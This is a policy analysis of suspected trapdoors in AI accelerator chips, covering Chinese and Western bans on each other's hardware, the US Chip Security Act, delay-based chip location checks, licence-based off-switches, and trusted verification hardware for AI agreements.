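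The Chinese article relies partly on *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report on controls that could help enforce export rules. The report did find that leading AI chips already had many of the necessary features, but it also found that some were missing and estimated that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years to develop. The article omits the report's statement that such controls do not require insecure back doors. It also criticizes the H20 for being slow and wasting electricity, which would matter little to someone who knew that the chip contained a trapdoor.

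Some Chinese experts were more careful. Pan Helin, who sits on an advisory committee of China's industry ministry, discussed the damage to Nvidia "if" its chips really had backdoor risks, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

### Could someone shut down an H20 remotely?

Readers of Schneier's post raised several technical objections. An accelerator sits inside a server and does not normally handle the server's network connection, so an outside command would have to pass through equipment that the owner controls. Metal racks and buildings block the satellite signals that a chip might use to find its position. If a chip needed a regular outside signal to keep working, the owner would discover this as soon as someone disconnected it. One reader added that a worried buyer could grind down a sample of chips and compare them with known good ones.

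These objections are strongest against the threat of a sudden shutdown at an isolated military site, and weaker against other threats. A trapdoor triggered by a timer needs no outside command. The tracking proposals in Washington would not require satellites, because they would measure how long a signal takes to reach a server. Nvidia's driver and firmware updates already reach the accelerator through the owner's software. Grinding down chips to inspect them would help a Chinese buyer little without a clean reference to compare them with.

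The H20 was also an unusually suitable target for US sabotage because Nvidia sold it almost exclusively in China. After Reuters reported on the trackers in AI server shipments that August, a Chinese buyer could reasonably conclude that the US government was willing to tamper with deliveries, though not that it had altered a chip.

In 2026 Washington began licensing the H200, a more powerful chip, for China. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, but according to Nvidia, the licences require each chip to be inspected in the United States before it goes to the customer. This lets Washington collect a 25 per cent tariff. It also gives buyers another reason to worry, because it puts every licensed chip within reach of American agencies, which would make interdiction much easier. Nobody has reported tampering during these inspections.

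### What happened to Nvidia's sales

Within two weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that officials were pressing companies, especially government-affiliated ones, to stop buying Nvidia chips. In September the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia product made for China. Washington began granting some H20 licences in August, but Nvidia reported that Beijing restricted the sales and that the company could not sell its inventory.

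The dispute then moved to the H200. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited quantities for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, which is at least three times the limit reported in July.

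Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Chinese companies still want the chips. At the end of October, one seller was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. These buyers seem to think a trapdoor is not likely enough to outweigh the chip's advantages. But they are considering only their own losses, while a government also has to consider what would happen if thousands of companies lost their computing power in the same week.

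### American restrictions on Chinese equipment

The US campaign against Huawei began with a 2012 report by the House Intelligence Committee, which advised American companies not to buy the firm's network equipment. The committee argued that the Chinese government could compel Huawei to cooperate and that the company had not answered questions about its ties to the state, but it published no example of a trapdoor.

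Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act turned the advice into law for the federal government. It has barred agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from Huawei or its Chinese rival ZTE since August 2019, and from contracting with companies that use that equipment since August 2020. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, which has to approve most electronic equipment that emits radio waves, stopped approving new models from both companies, citing an unacceptable risk to national security. Owners could keep using models it had already approved.

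From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the 2023 defence authorisation act bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, the foundry Huawei uses, or from the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT. Officials can extend the ban to other companies with ties to the Chinese government. Agencies do not have to remove equipment they already have, and agency heads can grant waivers. American companies can still buy these chips for products they do not sell to federal agencies.

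The United States has also tried to keep Huawei's AI accelerators out of other countries. In May 2025 the Commerce Department, without alleging a trapdoor, warned that anyone using certain Ascend chips might be breaking American export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology.

### Chinese restrictions on American chips

China's internet regulator opened its review of Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. It said Micron's products had serious network security problems and endangered important infrastructure, but it never made the problems public. Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government bodies and state-owned companies, had to stop buying from Micron, and Geopolitechs reports that many other Chinese companies became cautious. Micron could still sell memory to Chinese phone and car makers. In October 2025 Reuters reported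 that Micron planned to stop supplying chips for data centres in China.

In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of 18 processors it considered "safe and reliable", all from Chinese companies. Officials told government agencies to choose from such lists when they bought computers, which gradually shut out Intel and AMD.

The broadest restriction on AI accelerators dates from 2025. That November, Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on projects further along case by case. The guidance covered Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Beijing did not publish it, so its stated grounds are unknown.

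### European rules on high-risk suppliers

Britain had better access to Huawei's technology than any other foreign government. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre, overseen by British intelligence, that examined the company's source code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious engineering defects, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

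In July 2020 Britain banned purchases of new Huawei equipment for 5G mobile networks from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. It had not found a trapdoor, although it had better access to Huawei's code than any other government. It acted because new American sanctions would force Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, which Britain did not think it could check.

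The European Union's 5G "toolbox" of January 2020 recommends that member states keep high-risk suppliers out of the sensitive parts of their networks, but leaves the decision to them. Germany and its network operators agreed in 2024 to remove Huawei and ZTE components from core 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to replace the two companies' network management software by the end of 2029. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making such restrictions compulsory through a revision of the Cybersecurity Act. The revision would let the EU consider a supplier's home government as well as the quality of its product. It would cover 18 critical sectors, including data centres, so it could in principle apply to AI hardware.

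### Four explanations for a ban

A government could have several reasons for an expensive ban, and they lead to different expectations about whom it exempts and when it acts.

| Explanation | Likely exemptions | Likely timing | Who has to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret knowledge | Almost none for the affected product | Soon after the discovery | Military and intelligence users |
| Caution | Uses with low stakes or no good substitute | After news about the supplier or its government | Military and government users |
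| Industrial policy | Work that domestic products cannot yet do | As domestic products improve | Large buyers that the state can direct |
| Bargaining | Concessions during negotiations | Around talks, sanctions and summits | Customers whose loss hurts the other side most |

After the NSA learned that the US embassy in Moscow had been bugged, it quickly replaced the equipment without telling the public, a useful example of a government acting on secret knowledge.

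In Section 5949, by contrast, Congress gave agencies five years' notice and let them keep the chips they had. A government that knew of an active trapdoor in YMTC's memory would probably not have waited that long, though it might have warned its most sensitive users privately. China's Micron decision also left large markets open, including phones. If the regulator had found malicious circuits in Micron's memory, it would have had reason to worry about Chinese phones as well.

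The exemptions that let companies train models on Nvidia chips are even harder to explain if officials secretly know of trapdoors. Training puts a company's newest model on the chips, so it is an odd use to permit if officials believe the chips can steal or sabotage models. Chinese accelerators are also weakest at training, so Beijing would have reason to exempt it whether its motive was caution or industrial policy. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to AsiaOne. Officials who knew that Nvidia was building trapdoors would have reason to block those too, although the orders do not show that Beijing will allow delivery.

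The timing of China's actions suggests, but does not prove, that they were meant as bargaining tools. The regulator failed Micron on the last day of a G7 summit in Japan, seven months after Washington imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China. It summoned Nvidia only days after American and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). In September 2025 Chinese antitrust officials made a preliminary finding against Nvidia for offering Chinese customers degraded products. That finding makes sense as a way to put pressure on the company, but it is hard to see why a government that feared Nvidia's chips would complain that it could not get better ones.

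Caution can also explain why the Chinese government summoned Nvidia. The H20 had been on sale for more than a year by the time American plans to track chips made the news that July. Nvidia attributes the government's questions to proposals in Congress for mandatory chip features. Such proposals can therefore reduce a supplier's sales even if they never become law.

The Chinese notices of August 2025 were strictest for government and national security work. This fits caution or secret knowledge of a trapdoor better than industrial policy, since Huawei gains as much from a private company's order as from a ministry's. But the restrictions have not kept Nvidia's chips out of institutions close to the military. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s for its management school. Its cybersecurity school had rented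 servers with H200s that January, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

The university published the purchase on its website. It has more reason than most to fear American spies, since Chinese authorities accused the NSA in 2022 of hacking its network. The purchases suggest that nobody had told the university of a confirmed trapdoor, or that it ignored the warning. They are weaker evidence about the armed forces, which do not publish such records and may have stricter rules.

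Industrial policy best explains China's restrictions since late 2025. Beijing excluded all foreign AI chips from the data centres it helps to fund, and reserved inference for Chinese processors that can already do the work. Industrial policy explains the American ban on Huawei less well than caution does, because the United States has no large maker of mobile network equipment to protect. Most of the replacement orders went to Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. Section 5949 could reflect both motives, since it also protects Micron from two Chinese competitors.

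How much a ban should change an outsider's mind depends on how readily governments impose one without secret knowledge. Suppose the chance that a product has a trapdoor known to the buyer's government is 5 per cent, and that such a government would ban it 90 per cent of the time. If it would also ban 40 per cent of comparable products for other reasons, a ban raises the probability to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 11%

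If it would ban only 10 per cent of them for other reasons, the same ban raises the probability to about 32 per cent. Washington and Beijing now restrict each other's technology so often that the first figure is closer to their situation. A ban would be much stronger evidence if it came from a country with no chip industry to protect and no quarrel with the supplier, especially if that country gave up a better product and bought nothing from the supplier's rival.

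## Laws and designs for openly declared tracking and shutdown

When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, it cited American proposals to track exported chips. The most important of these, the Chip Security Act, was close to becoming law in December 2026. Under the act, advanced American AI chips sold abroad would be tracked with their buyers' knowledge.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

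Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. It then had eight sponsors, four from each party. Its sponsors have since rewritten it several times. One detailed later version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill.

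The June version covers chips and computers in the existing export-control categories for advanced computing, but only those that their makers designed or marketed for data centres. It exempts ordinary processors (CPUs), chips that mainly route network traffic, and everything inside the United States. Exporters would have to secure each covered product with a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern. Those countries include every country under an American arms embargo, as China is. The Commerce Department could accept any of these mechanisms:

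- regular audits or inventories at the site the buyer named
- regular statements from an American-based company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips and has kept secure control of them
- location signals, in which a chip answers a trusted server through secure software or firmware
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

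The Commerce Department could set different rules for different regions and companies. An American cloud company might only have to file statements, while a little-known reseller might have to use location signals. Audits would let an isolated data centre comply without connecting its chips to the internet. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, presents this option as a strength.

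In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random or short-notice ones. An owner who knows the date can hide the evidence. Even a small audit can be effective if it is a surprise. If 20 of a site's 1,000 chips are missing, an inspector who arrives unannounced and checks for 100 chips chosen at random from the sales records has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. With a month's notice, the owner might be able to bring all 20 back for the day.

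After the law's passage, Commerce would have 210 days to report which mechanisms it planned to use, 270 days to propose rules and one year to make them final. It would review possible improvements two years after passage and have up to two more years to require them. If the law passed in December 2026, stronger requirements might not arrive until the end of 2030, by which time data centres will have replaced many of the chips they use today.

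The final rules could require companies to tell Commerce when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when they find signs of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Commerce could also keep a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. The register would show Washington how much American computing power each country had and who was using it, which would be an open version of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

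The bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a "geofence" that stops a chip from working outside a set area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. The clauses that set these limits do not ban kill switches or change Commerce's other export-control powers.

### From the 2025 bill to the defence bill

The earliest plans went further. Bill Foster, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, told Reuters before its introduction that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The House's original text left that out but required Commerce to study ways to change how smuggled chips function. If the department found such a method appropriate, it would have had to require it within two years.

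A House redraft of the *Chip Security Act* dated 15 July 2025, about two weeks before the H20 summons, added the clause about kill switches. But the bill formally before Congress was still the May version, and Chinese officials who read it would have seen that it could lead to remote shutdown.

| | Original bill, May 2025 | Redraft, July 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
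| Accepted methods | Any feasible form of location verification | Adds audits, company statements and signals as examples | Much the same |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study changing smuggled chips | No instruction to require a kill switch | No instruction to require a kill switch |

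In August 2025 Huizenga drafted an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* to attach the Act to that year's defence bill, but the Act did not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42–0, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the new version had benefited from the Trump administration's technical help and from industry feedback.

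The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires it only as far as is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. The department would therefore have considerable influence over how strict its own task was.

By July, the Senate's package of changes to the defence bill included the Act and two other measures on chip exports, despite what the Office of Senator Banks (2026) called significant opposition from the tech industry. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). Lawmakers said that espionage allegations around Nvidia in November had made Congress more likely to act (The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, 2026).

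The negotiated defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026. It includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on that date, and negotiators may have changed its June wording.

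### Measuring distance by delay

A server can work out the greatest possible distance to a chip from how quickly the chip replies. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The server signs the message cryptographically, so the chip can reject messages from anyone else.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that only this chip holds, and sends it back.
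3. The server checks the chip's signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server converts that time into a maximum distance.

If t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, the chip is no farther away than

d = vt / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km of the server. A cheat with a dedicated radio link could keep the chip farther away and still reply in the same time, because radio waves travel through air at about 300,000 km per second. The safe limit for a 10-millisecond reply is therefore 1,500 km.

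Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Singapore, and a smuggler takes it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds to reach the chip and return by fibre, or 17 by radio. The chip would fail a test that required a reply within 10 milliseconds, however good the smuggler's equipment was. The smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem closer.

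The check is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1 millisecond to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. Every millisecond of signing time or network detours adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, so a chip that really is in Hanoi could easily fail. More servers close to the licensed data centres would help, but someone would have to pay for them and guard them.

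The random number prevents a smuggler from replaying an old reply. The signature prevents a different computer from answering in the chip's place, unless the smuggler has extracted the private key. With the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for an accelerator in Shenzhen. The scheme is therefore only as secure as the chip's protection of its key against an owner who can take the chip apart.

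A smuggler can also leave the chip offline. Washington would know that the chip had stopped responding, but not whether it was in China, in storage or broken. Smugglers would lose nothing by this unless a missing response led to an audit or a refusal of further sales. A location check also doesn't reveal who is using a chip, so accelerators in a Malaysian data centre will pass even when a Chinese company is renting them.

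Much of the necessary equipment already exists. According to S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), Foster has described using chips' existing features to verify them through cryptographic challenges. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 accelerators.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Because installing the software is optional, a smuggler would leave it off, but it could still help an honest data centre show that its chips were where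 they should be.

### An off-switch that depends on licences

A location check only reports a problem. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes a way to stop an unauthorised chip from working. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small, independent "security blocks" spread among the circuits that do its calculations.

Each block produces a new random number for each licence. The licensing authority signs a licence containing this number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block lets its part of the chip run until the licence is used up. The owner cannot reuse a licence or copy it to another chip, because the number will not match.

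The design uses many blocks to stop an owner with a laboratory from bypassing them. Such an owner might bypass one block by cutting a wire, but would have to do the same to nearly all of them. Suppose that a chip has 1,000 blocks, and that an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of bypassing each one without ruining the chip. The chance of bypassing all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If each block used 100,000 transistors, all 1,000 would take up only about 0.05 per cent of the transistors in a Blackwell chip.

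This arithmetic assumes that the blocks fail independently. If they all share a design mistake, an attacker who learns to fool one can fool every block in every chip. An attacker who stole the authority's signing key would gain even more, because they could issue unlimited licences. Adding different kinds of block, as Petrie suggests, reduces the danger of a shared mistake, but the foundry could still leave out or weaken the blocks.

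Licences would also let the supplier state shut down chips in an isolated data centre, where a hidden shutdown command would be difficult to deliver. The state would stop issuing licences and wait for the current ones to run out. Staff could carry the one-time numbers out of the site and the new licences in, so the operator could not cite isolation as a reason to refuse the system.

Shorter licences give the supplier more power. If licences last 30 days and different owners renew on different dates, half the chips will stop within about 15 days of the supplier ending renewals. Year-long licences would be of little use in a crisis. Very short ones would leave every customer exposed to a failure at the licensing authority, or to an attacker who blocked the renewals.

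The Chip Security Act would not require anything like this. But Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

### The dispute over mandates

Supporters argue that better tracking would let Washington approve more exports. At present, officials who doubt that chips will stay in a country can only refuse the sale or limit its size. The stated hope in the original bill was that detecting smuggling would make larger and faster shipments possible. Under the June version, Commerce would recommend looser export rules for chips with the mechanisms but would not have to adopt any, so buyers would be accepting tracking without a guarantee of looser rules in return.

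Industry groups doubt that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also want the technology tested globally before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because companies have little reason to deploy the technology globally without the law. It adds that chips already report their temperature and power use, so reporting location would require little technical change.

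Foster says that Nvidia privately agrees with the supporters on this point. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical measures with Nvidia representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He also said they never put anything in writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

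Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But his account fits what Nvidia has said and done in public. The company has called location verification by software "technically feasible to develop", and it sells to customers who can already monitor where their chips are. The industry's argument that location checks are infeasible is therefore weak for ordinary data centres with an internet connection. Nvidia's reported remark does not show whether the checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

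Nvidia's public objection is about security and trust more than feasibility. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued during the H20 dispute that hackers could exploit any built-in kill switch or backdoor. This is a strong argument against an off-switch, because someone who stole the signing key or found a flaw in the licensing system could stop many data centres at once. It is weaker against a location check. A hacker who took over the servers that run the check would learn where chips were and could make honest owners look like smugglers, but could not change what the chips do.

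The risk increases if the check needs new privileged firmware. That code would run on chips around the world and answer outside messages, and any bug in it would give attackers a new way in. The bill's sponsors recognise this danger, since the June version requires Commerce to assess whether stronger mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities and to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risks.

Chinese critics such as Yuyuan Tantian treat tracking as a step towards shutdown. If Washington adopts tracking and one of the bill's sponsors plans compulsory operating licences, buyers have some reason to expect more controls.

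That suspicion can lose a supplier sales even if the mechanism is harmless. The buyer in the earlier example switched to a domestic chip once a trapdoor in the foreign one seemed more than 7.5 per cent likely. The supplier would therefore lose the sale if a tracking law raised the buyer's estimate from 5 to 8 per cent.

The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group that includes Nvidia, similarly warns that the three chip measures could undermine American competitiveness. The damage would be greatest in countries that can choose Huawei. The law would put little extra revenue at risk in China, where Beijing already restricts Nvidia's sales.

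### The Clipper chip as a precedent

Both sides of this debate can learn from the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. It was meant to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen with legal authorisation. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key in encrypted form. Investigators who obtained both halves of the chip's own key could recover the call's key from the block and use it to decrypt the conversation.

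In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way round the police access built into the Clipper chip. Each call carried a block of data that let the police decrypt it, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit code to check that the block was genuine. About one in 65,536 random blocks would pass this check, so a user could find one that worked by trial and error in about 40 minutes on average. The call would then have the chip's full encryption, but the police could not decrypt it. This meant that the people the government most wanted to hear could escape a control that still applied to everyone else.

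The government also kept the encryption algorithm secret, so customers had to trust the NSA's assurance that it was sound. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed the plan, and foreign buyers had no reason to want encryption that the US government held the keys to. Few private customers bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

Clipper is a close precedent for an off-switch, because a government or company would again hold a powerful key to other people's equipment. It is a weaker precedent for location checks, which would reveal a chip's position and identity but not the data inside it. The market is also different, since other sellers offered encryption without the listening key in the 1990s, while a customer who wants the best AI accelerators in 2026 has few alternatives to Nvidia.

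After Clipper failed, the NSA promoted Dual_EC, the random number generator with a possible secret key, without telling customers about any access it might have. An intelligence agency may therefore look for a hidden control when buyers reject an open one. Supporters of declared controls can cite this risk to argue for accepting a narrow mechanism that outsiders can examine.

### Whether disclosure replaces hidden access or covers for it

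A declared control can reduce the incentive for a trapdoor by openly giving the state some of what it wants. But it can also make a trapdoor harder to find. The break-even rule compares these two effects.

Suppose hidden access through a trapdoor is worth 20 to a state, exposure would do it 200 in harm, and the chance of exposure is 12 per cent. The expected loss is 24, so the state should not install the trapdoor. Now suppose a declared control already provides 5 of the 20, so the trapdoor adds only 15. If nothing else changed, the state would have even less reason to install it. But if the declared control also helped conceal the trapdoor, halving the chance of exposure to 6 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 12, which is less than the 15 the state would gain by installing it.

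How a declared control affects the use of hidden trapdoors depends on which control the state declares. A location check does not let a state steal a model or stop a chip, so it removes little of the incentive to build a trapdoor that could. It also gives a trapdoor little cover if it uses signing features that the chip already has. The main worry is its regular messages to a server, since a few extra bits hidden in each reply could report on the owner's work. A fixed, published message format would leave less room for hidden bits.

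A state that can openly disable a chip by withholding its licence has little need for a hidden kill switch, and an open switch can deter an opponent, which a hidden one cannot. But an open switch also builds the means of stopping the chip into the silicon. Someone who wanted secret control would only have to make the licensing circuits accept a second public key, or ignore a valid licence when a certain signal arrived. An inspector would expect to find circuits that could halt the chip, so their presence would not arouse suspicion.

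Buyers can change the result by inspecting the declared mechanism. If the design is public and independent laboratories can compare it with the chip, the chance of exposure may rise instead of falling. At a 15 per cent chance of exposure, the expected loss in the example is 30, twice the trapdoor's added value. Publishing only the tracking software helps much less, because whoever installs a trapdoor can put it in the part of the accelerator that remains secret.

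### Hardware that both states have to trust

Under the Chip Security Act, only the US government has to trust the mechanism. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development would be harder to monitor, because both governments would have to trust the same equipment. If the equipment were in a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials would fear that it was stealing models or could sabotage them, while American officials would fear that China had tampered with it to hide violations.

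Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on the similar problem of confirming that an object is a real warhead when its owner will not reveal the design. One solution is an "information barrier", a closed instrument that takes a detailed radiation measurement and shows only whether the object passed. The owner must trust that the instrument leaks nothing else, and the inspector must trust that the result is genuine.

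Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an instrument for verifying the dismantlement of nuclear weapons around the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple II, and described it in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019). When the 6502 was designed, nobody could have expected inspectors to use it on warheads decades later, so nobody had a reason to add a trapdoor for that purpose. It also has only a few thousand transistors, so experts from both sides could check them one by one.

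An AI monitor would need a faster chip than the 6502, but the chip could still be far simpler than an accelerator. The two states could publish a joint design and have it made with an older process, such as 90 nanometres, so that inspectors could use an electron microscope to compare the chip's features with the layout. Because the design would be open, inspectors could check it before using it as a reference, which foreign buyers of Nvidia's chips cannot do.

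They would then have to make sure that the installed monitors matched the ones they had tested. Suppose a factory delivers 20 monitors and the inspecting state picks ten at random to take apart. If the other state has doctored four of the 20, the chance that the inspectors pick none of the four is only about 4 per cent. If it has doctored only one, they would miss it half the time. The inspectors could not reuse the dismantled monitors, and both states would have to seal the rest before either was left alone with them, since either might alter them.

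Each state could also make its own copy of the monitor in a factory it trusted. If both copies received the same data, a disagreement between them would reveal a fault or tampering. To prevent leaks, the data centre's owner could insist that all reports pass through its own copy last, in a format too limited to carry a model's secrets, such as only "within the limit" or "over the limit".

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. If three layers each missed a violation 30 per cent of the time and failed independently, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. If two of them relied on the same compromised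 chip, the chance of all three missing it would be higher.

Many of these technologies do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a capable attacker. A chip made with an older process would have difficulty processing all the traffic inside a modern data centre, so it might have to check only samples. Inspectors could ask the owner to repeat a sampled calculation on a trusted computer and compare the answers. But large AI calculations do not always give exactly the same result twice, so inspectors would have to allow some difference, which a dishonest owner could use to hide cheating. Seals and protective cases would have to resist tampering by a government that had the equipment in its own building for years.

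External monitors would not show that the accelerators are free of trapdoors either. A timer inside an Nvidia or Huawei chip would produce no unusual traffic until it went off, so a state could comply with the agreement and still be vulnerable to its rival's hardware. Monitors cover only the data centres that a state declares. To find a hidden one, the other state would have to look for evidence such as unexplained electricity use, chips unaccounted for in sales records, or information from a worker.
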